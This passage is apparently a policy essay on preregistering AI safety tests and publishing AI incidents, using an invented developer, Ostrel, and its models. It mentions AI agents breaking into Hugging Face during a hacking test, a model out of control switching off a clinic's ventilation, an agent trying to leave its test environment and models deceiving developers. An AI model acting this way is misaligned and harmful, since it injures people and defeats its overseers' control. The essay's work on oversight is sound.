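On 3 March, a trial run shows that six of the networks are faulty and nobody could break into them. Ostrel replaces them and explains why. The old entry stays public, so readers can see that Ostrel made the change before the final run and did not change the threshold.

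Ostrel carries out the final run on 15 March. It releases Tern 3 on 12 April, and the results are due the same day:

| | Tern 3 | Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 17 | 6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11% to 26% | 3% to 12% |
| Unplanned actions outside the test | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier runs on development versions | 9 | 4 |
| Highest score in those runs | 21 | 7 |

Without the registry, Ostrel could truthfully have announced that Tern 3 scored 17%, below its danger threshold of 20%. But the confidence interval includes 20%, so the registered rule commits Ostrel to treating the model as dangerous. Anyone can now check whether the released version has the extra safeguards that Ostrel promised.

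The row for unplanned actions serves the same purpose as the adverse-event tables in a drug trial. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, so a table of only their scores would have left out the most important event.

The earlier runs matter because AI tests are easy to repeat. Suppose Tern 3's true success rate is 20%, and Ostrel tests it on 20 different sets of 100 networks but publishes only the lowest score. That score has about a 40% chance of being 12 or less, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

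### Existing proposals

Several groups have already designed parts of such a system. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a checklist for model reports with the help of 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) about chemical and biological weapons, though they think it could easily extend to hacking. It asks a developer to state, among other things:

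- what danger the test is relevant to, and which results would rule that danger in or out
- how many questions it has and who or what graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score
- how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

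STREAM's item on safeguards addresses the common trick of testing a model only with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. STREAM also asks what evidence would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong, and whether the developer registered that evidence beforehand. It doesn't require registration, and because it judges the reporting rather than the test, a developer could score well on it with a bad test.

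PREP-Eval adds a registration step. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a plan, then file all this in a time-stamped repository before they collect any data. They can change the plan later, as a drug company can, but they must explain every departure in a report they file when they finish. Both filings can be private, which would help a developer protect its secrets, but the public would then see neither. Carro and colleagues think the protocol is most valuable for small and medium-sized teams, whereas frontier developers already have their own procedures.

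*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for researchers who run experiments on models they access over the internet. They must record the date of access as well as the version, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. They must also give the full text of every instruction to the model. Giving the full text makes sense in academic research, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, the instructions may be what most needs protecting.

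Other proposals would register models instead of tests. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a list of frontier models. Developers would register each qualifying model before public release, describe its size, training data and test results, and check the entry twice a year. Much of the list could be confidential, so it would inform officials more than the public. Developers would also be required to report results only from tests they had chosen to run.

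The method of enforcement that McKernon and colleagues propose is more promising. Businesses that use frontier models would have to check that the models are registered, so an unregistered model would lose customers. Medical journals used similar pressure when they refused to publish unregistered trials. The FDA has never fined anyone for missing trial results, so pressure from customers may work better than a penalty that officials are reluctant to impose. McKernon and colleagues also propose fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover.

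Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", where companies would register new products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. High-risk systems could be released only if they met set thresholds. This goes well beyond the real ClinicalTrials.gov, which publishes results but doesn't decide which drugs go on sale. Combining publication with licensing could make the registry harder to pass into law, since developers that would accept publication might oppose licensing.

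**Tiered disclosure** deals with evidence that a developer won't publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed it for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Who can examine the evidence | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Nobody outside | Background only, and not that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate |

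Reviewers could challenge a developer's choice of tier. If Ostrel showed its hidden networks to a panel, it could draw a qualified conclusion from the test. If it showed them to nobody, it could mention the test but not use it to justify releasing Tern 3. This seems to be the fairest of the proposals, because a developer can keep any secret as long as it doesn't ask people to rely on it. But the conference could enforce the rule only on papers, and developers usually publish safety claims on their own websites. The rule would have little effect unless a state applied it to transparency reports.

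### Does the design fit?

**It is hard to say what counts as one study.** A drug trial has a first and last patient, but an AI developer may run the same hacking test on dozens of versions of a model, adjusting the test each time. This is often good practice. NAAIMES (2026), a guide on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, includes experiments to draw out a model's full abilities and a stage for debugging the test. If every run needed its own entry, the registry would fill with failed experiments and engineers would waste time on forms.

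PREP-Eval suggests a way round this. Evaluators say in advance which tests will track progress during development and which they will use on the final model. The registry then needs a full entry only for the tests that a developer relies on when it decides to release a model or use it widely inside the company. For the rest, a count of runs and the highest score would be enough, as in Ostrel's table.

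Developers also have an incentive to test half-heartedly, which drug companies mostly lack. A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities makes a model look safer, and a developer can get one by giving the model too little time or poor tools. The registry entry should therefore set a minimum effort, such as the number of attempts and the tools available. Some testing has no fixed questions, for example when experts spend a week looking for any way to make a model misbehave. A developer can still register who will search, for how long and with what access, and then report what they found.

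Results also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They recommend stating the conditions under which each audit finding holds. Registry entries could include these conditions, so that readers know when Ostrel's 17% no longer describes the product they are using.

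The one-year deadline in the clinical trial rules is too long for AI, because developers often replace a model within months, and a warning published a year after testing might concern a product that few people still used. AI rules should instead tie publication to release, as SB 53 does. A model that never reaches the public still needs a deadline, because the developer may use it internally or build the next one from it. Without a deadline, a developer could also avoid publishing its worst result by cancelling the release, much as drug companies could once withhold a trial's results by abandoning the drug.

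Publishing results on the day of release is too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release. An outside evaluator could receive the results a few weeks earlier, but that would slow releases in a very competitive market, and developers would resist it more than any paperwork.

**Test details could help attackers.** ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: data with safety-critical information, insights from adversarial testing that would help malicious users, and test questions that could leak into training data and ruin the test. Ostrel can still report that it planned a hacking test, set a threshold of 20% and got 17 successes without publishing the questions. STREAM proposes giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute,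 and printing that body's statement in the model report. Readers then don't have to rely only on the company selling the model, though they do have to trust the independent body.

In a few cases, publishing even the score may be dangerous, because criminals could use it to choose a model. That could justify withholding the score while the developer fixes the problem, but not leaving the test off the list.

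**An entry may reveal an unreleased product.** There are so few frontier developers that rivals might infer from a new registration that a launch is near. The registry could accept a sealed, time-stamped entry and publish it when the model is released, much as ClinicalTrials.gov withholds entries for trials of unapproved devices. This would keep the launch date secret and barely reduce safety, since nobody outside the company is using the model yet.

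A certified delay of the results is harder to defend, because several generations of AI models could come out in two years. A shorter delay is reasonable if an outside body gets the results immediately and the public entry shows that they are delayed. Rivals may still learn from a result showing that a particular kind of training makes models deceptive, which is the same trade-off as with failed drugs.

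**Developers could test first and register later.** This objection worries me most. A clinical trial needs hospitals, an ethics board and often hundreds of volunteers, so many people know it took place, whereas two engineers can test a model in an afternoon. If they like the score, they can register a plan for the same test the next morning and run it again. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and an evaluator who has already run the test can't easily make them.

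Auditors with access to a developer's computer logs could check when it first ran a test, and employees could report tests that the developer had hidden. Regulators could also choose some of the tests. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes a version of this in which the developer must predict its model's results on tests that the developer has not been allowed to run. If the predictions are poor, the regulator can demand more thorough testing. Ostrel could not pick a flattering test under that system, and a bad prediction would show that it understood Tern 3 less well than it thought.

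## Choosing how to publish AI incidents

Developers can't register incidents in advance, as they can safety tests, so someone has to report each incident afterwards. How honestly that person writes depends on who will read the report. A regulator could follow the FDA and publish each AI incident under the company's name, or follow NASA and have a neutral body remove the names first. It could also publish only totals.

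### One incident, published three ways

Ostrel, the invented frontier developer, lost control of a model that switched off a clinic's ventilation and injured two patients. Suppose the model was Tern 2, and that Ostrel's engineers had noticed odd behaviour two weeks earlier but were too busy finishing Tern 3 to investigate. The public might read any of these:

> **Named record.** On 1 March 2027 Ostrel lost control of Tern 2 during internal use. The model switched off a clinic's ventilation and injured two patients. Engineers had noticed unusual behaviour on 15 February but did not investigate.

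> **De-identified record.** In early 2027 a developer lost control of a model during internal use, and the model injured people outside the company. Engineers had noticed unusual behaviour two weeks earlier but did not investigate.

> **Aggregate release.** Loss of control, 2027: six incidents.

With the named record, a business that uses Tern 2 can ask Ostrel what went wrong, and the patients learn that Ostrel had a warning. Ostrel would therefore be tempted to leave the warning out. The de-identified record is no use to Ostrel's customers, but Ostrel is more likely to include the warning, which is the part other developers most need. The total doesn't show anyone how to prevent another incident.

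| | Named record | De-identified record | Aggregate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candour** | Weak, because the company has reasons to report late and vaguely | Strong, if reporters believe nobody can trace them | Depends on who reads the original reports |
| **Public learning** | Good for causes and for choosing products | Good for causes only | Trends at most |
| **Accountability** | Strong | Weak | Almost none |
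| **Danger from details** | High, unless an editor removes the method | High, unless an editor removes the method | Low |

Other developers also learn from named disclosures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A yearly total would have given them no reason to search their records that summer.

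Accountability doesn't always require publicity. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Those laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

An editor who withholds a dangerous method until Ostrel fixes the problem may still publish it too soon. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, point out that an attack on one AI system will often work on others. Wei and Heim write that fixing an AI safety failure in the model itself is harder than patching an ordinary security hole. The editor should therefore warn other developers before publishing the method, and set a date to review the decision so that the method isn't withheld indefinitely.

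### Anonymity with five developers

De-identification works for NASA partly because it receives about 100,000 reports a year from crews at many airlines. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI labs, so a reader could correctly guess the developer in an anonymous report about one time in five, even with no other information.

Details make guessing easier. Suppose the industry has 40 incidents a year, and the neutral body labels each one by month, by one of five types, and by one of three stages of development (training, testing or use). That makes 12 × 5 × 3 = 180 combinations, so the average combination holds about 0.2 incidents. If incidents fall evenly and independently across *k* combinations, the chance that an incident shares its labels with none of the other 39 is:

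(1 − 1/*k*)^39

With 180 combinations, this is about 80%, so roughly 32 of the 40 incidents would be the only one with their labels. A journalist who has heard that one company's agents broke into a business during testing in July could find the matching entry and read the rest of it. Broader categories help:

| Labels | Combinations | Average incidents in each | Incidents alone in their combination |
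|---|---|---|---|
| Month, type and stage | 180 | 0.2 | 32 |
| Quarter, type and stage | 60 | 0.7 | 21 |
| Quarter and type | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Year and type | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Real incidents cluster, so an unusual incident would be easier to identify than these figures suggest. Sharing labels with other incidents also only partly hides an incident's source. If two incidents share the same labels and Ostrel knows one is its own, the other must have come from Ostrel or one of about four rivals.

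The yearly table protects developers best, but it would not show that incidents jumped in September or that most happened in testing. The publisher could instead keep the quarterly table and blank out any combination with only one or two incidents. That would hide about 11 of the 20 combinations, including the new and unusual types that readers most need to know about.

If the neutral body waited until 2029 to publish Ostrel's incident, Ostrel would probably have replaced Tern 2 by then, so the news would lose it few sales. But another developer could ignore the same warning signs in the meantime, and the journalist might still recognise the incident, because waiting doesn't increase the number of incidents that share its combination of details. The body could warn the big developers privately in the first week, but Matias and Zhang are concerned that capable AI is no longer confined to those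 companies. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. A private warning to five companies would not reach people who build products with such models.

Near misses may be easier to anonymize because there are more of them. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, 40 harmful AI incidents would imply 12,000 near misses, an average of 67 in each of the 180 combinations. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar ratio. But even with only a few hundred near-miss reports, a neutral body could combine several into one lesson without giving a date or naming a company.

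### The case for a safe harbour

A **safe harbour** is a rule that protects someone from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. NASA's version protects individual pilots, while most AI proposals would protect companies.

Companies have reason to fear legal consequences from their own reports. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks this is why companies have contributed so little to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms that he founded. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. A company that watched that trial might prefer to record harms as "bug reports" and "user complaints".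 Wei and Heim warn that firms may keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used against them in court, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. This supports protecting individuals who report, but it is weaker evidence for protecting companies, which have lawyers and can weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the cost of a safeguard.

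### The case against one

Suppose a safeguard would cost Ostrel $5 million and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 2%, preventing $8 million of expected harm. Ostrel should buy the safeguard if it has to pay for the accident. But if filing an honest report afterwards frees it from paying, it saves money by not buying the safeguard, and the injured patients bear the loss. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other rules on frontier AI.

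Justin Flores argues in a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that NASA's offer of immunity in exchange for reports also depends on the FAA's ability to catch pilots without their help. Air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place, so a pilot has a good reason to report first. An AI regulator has no comparable way to detect incidents. If Ostrel expects nobody to notice an incident, immunity gives it little reason to report it. Flores also thinks lawmakers would struggle to win support for such an offer after a summer in which AI agents escaped.

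Immunity from prosecution may be worth even less. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. Lawsuits are probably the bigger threat to companies, but protection from them would also harm victims most.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability and immunity with a no-fault fund, which pays victims without lawsuits. With such a fund, the two patients could receive money quickly without proving that Ostrel was careless. But if every developer paid the same amount into the fund, Ostrel would still have too little reason to buy the safeguard.

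### Narrower protections

"Safe harbour" can mean several things, and the differences matter a great deal to the patients:

| Protection | What Ostrel gains | What the patients lose |
|---|---|---|
| No-admission rule, as for FDA reports | It can deny that its report admits fault | Almost nothing |
| Officials may not use the report to punish Ostrel | Officials need other evidence to fine it | No money, but Ostrel may escape a fine |
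| Lawyers may not obtain the report | It can write frankly about its mistakes | Possibly their best evidence |
| Nobody may sue over a reported event | It avoids paying damages | Their compensation, unless a fund pays |
| Ostrel may not punish employees who report | Nothing directly | Nothing, and they may gain a witness |

Advocates of a safe harbour mostly ask for less than the fourth row describes. Gailmard and colleagues would protect a company from punitive enforcement if it reports promptly and openly, unless it was wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy think tank IAPS, proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Neither says plainly that injured people should lose the right to sue.

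Protecting employees comes closest to what NASA does. An Ostrel engineer who noticed the odd behaviour on 15 February could have told a neutral body without fear of dismissal. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes but, as Wei and Heim point out, the AI industry has almost no unions. Engineers would therefore probably need a law to protect them. Even then, Ostrel could guess who reported the behaviour if only a few people had seen it.

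*President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that a December memo tells US agencies to encourage companies to report cyber threats voluntarily by easing their liability. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the memo covers security incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

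The memo might cover a break-in by an AI agent, but probably not a model that deceived its developer without breaching any security. It may also help victims of attacks more than AI developers. In November the White House's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Protecting a bank that reports an attack is easier to justify than protecting the developer whose model carried it out.

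### Where the main proposals disagree

GovAI published the most demanding proposals in September 2026. It wants governments to:

- make companies report near misses as well as incidents
- cover models in training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- make it easier to tell whose AI agent did something
- specify what data developers must keep
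- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- check that developers fix what failed, and share the lessons across the industry

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum favors much narrower compulsory reporting. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and narrow rules would spare them work and embarrassment. The Forum argues that broad duties would overwhelm officials with unhelpful reports and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

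| | GovAI | Gailmard and colleagues | Wei and Heim | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near misses** | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, unless severe | Usually voluntary, could be compulsory, never punished | Generally voluntary |
| **Compulsion** | Broader than today | Narrow at first, then reviewed | For severe harm, with voluntary channels alongside | Narrow and precisely defined |
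| **Independent investigation** | Required for serious cases | Regulators and academics study the reports | No firm rule, but they praise the NTSB's independence | No requirement; developers lead the response |
| **Publication** | Lessons shared across the industry | Open access to anonymised data | Depends on the system's purpose | Formal reports go to authorities |

The disagreement about near misses is partly about volume. If AI really had 12,000 a year, a small agency could not read them all carefully. Gailmard and colleagues and Wei and Heim, who have no member companies to protect, also worry about flooding officials with reports. That concern is a reason to define the most serious near misses precisely, but it doesn't justify leaving all near-miss reporting voluntary. Most large freight railroads stayed out of a voluntary system for years. With only five or six frontier developers,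 the absence of even one would leave a large gap.

The Forum can cite its own voluntary exchange, which its members agreed to in March 2025. It says the exchange led to concrete safety and security improvements in its first year, but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. Outsiders can't check whether the exchange works well.

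The two sides may disagree less about deadlines than they seem to. The Forum objects to deadlines that force companies to explain an incident before they understand it. Wei and Heim suggest a short first report that the company can amend later, which would address most of that objection.

GovAI's case is strongest on investigations. OpenAI decided what the Hugging Face investigators could study. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that describing agents as "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. An investigator would also need the power to choose the dates and questions, which a revocable promise does not provide.

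Other proposals start from what Congress might accept. One, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons such as bioweapons, but would keep reporting of near misses voluntary. McGregor proposes that governments begin with security incidents, because officials already collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies are used to it. He also points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define the main terms and set out a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is realistic, but it could miss cases where a chatbot harms someone without a security breach.

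### A combined design

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work well for both learning and punishment, because the two aims need different rules. For AI, a regulator could handle serious events and a neutral body could handle near misses. The deadlines below are suggestions.

**Named records for serious events.** A developer would have to report any death or serious injury, any break-in to another organisation's systems, and any loss of control with effects outside the company. The duty would cover training, testing and internal use. Ostrel would send a short notice within 72 hours, and the regulator would publish an entry within 30 days with these details:

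- the developer and the model
- the dates of the event and of its discovery, and who discovered it
- the harm and its severity
- whether Ostrel has fixed the problem
- what kind of information the regulator withheld, and when it will review that decision

An independent investigator would examine the worst cases, and Ostrel would have to preserve its logs. Publishing the report would not count as an admission of fault, but the patients could read it and sue.

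As with voluntary disclosure, the developer that looks hardest for incidents would have the longest public record, and it might lose customers to a more dangerous company. Showing who discovered each incident would help readers judge these records, and large fines for hiding incidents would make carelessness less attractive.

Reports from outsiders would help too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "citizen reporting". Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which prepares one report for several developers and databases, but in July 2026 it could deliver reports to only a few of them. A public record would still be unfair to careful developers in the early years, when few outsiders know what to look for.

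**Confidential near-miss reports with public lessons.** Suppose an Ostrel agent tries to leave its test environment and the last safeguard stops it. Ostrel would have to tell the neutral body, because only luck may have prevented an incident. Reporting less serious near misses would be voluntary, and any employee could report one directly to the body. Neither the regulator nor a plaintiff could obtain the reports, but they could still obtain Ostrel's original logs, much as hospital records remain available under the Patient Safety Act.

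The neutral body would then publish the lesson. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, gives a good rule in CircleID: "reports confidential, lessons public". He would allow only narrow, documented, time-limited exceptions. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but would not decide alone whether to publish. SAFE, the draft exchange for AI findings, has no public body playing the role NASA does in aviation, and admits governments only as observers.

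Confidentiality could also protect a developer that keeps making the same mistake. Ostrel might report 12 near misses of one kind and fix nothing, and its customers would never know. The neutral body could tell the regulator if Ostrel ignored a written warning for 90 days. But every exception gives companies a reason to report less, and the body might have to name a developer before anyone knew how much less candid companies would become as a result. It would be sensible to test this part for two or three years, as GovAI suggests for safe harbours, and then compare the reports with what investigators find in developers' logs.

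**Totals with denominators.** Each year the regulator would publish the number of incidents and a measure of AI use, such as the hours AI agents worked. Gailmard and colleagues identify the lack of such usage data as a problem for AI reporting but don't solve it.

To protect near-miss reporters, the regulator could publish one table by type and another by stage of development, without combining them. With 40 near misses, rows would average 8 in the first table and about 13 in the second. The regulator should also count near misses separately from serious events. Otherwise a reader could subtract the named records from the total to work out what remained.

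There is probably no good denominator for a rate of AI incidents. An agent that works twice as fast does twice as much in an hour, so its hourly rate of incidents could double even if each task is as safe as before. Rates per task are hard to compare too, because one task may take a minute and another a week. Millions of harmless conversations could also hide a rise in dangerous incidents among a few thousand powerful agents. The regulator could publish both hours and tasks for each stage of development, and readers should distrust any trend that appears in only one of the two rates.

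Developers would object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, which is a reasonable concern with so few companies. If Ostrel and one rival accounted for most of the industry's hours of use, Ostrel could subtract its own hours from the total to estimate the rival's. Rounding the total would hide small changes in the rival's business but still let readers see whether incidents were growing much faster than use.
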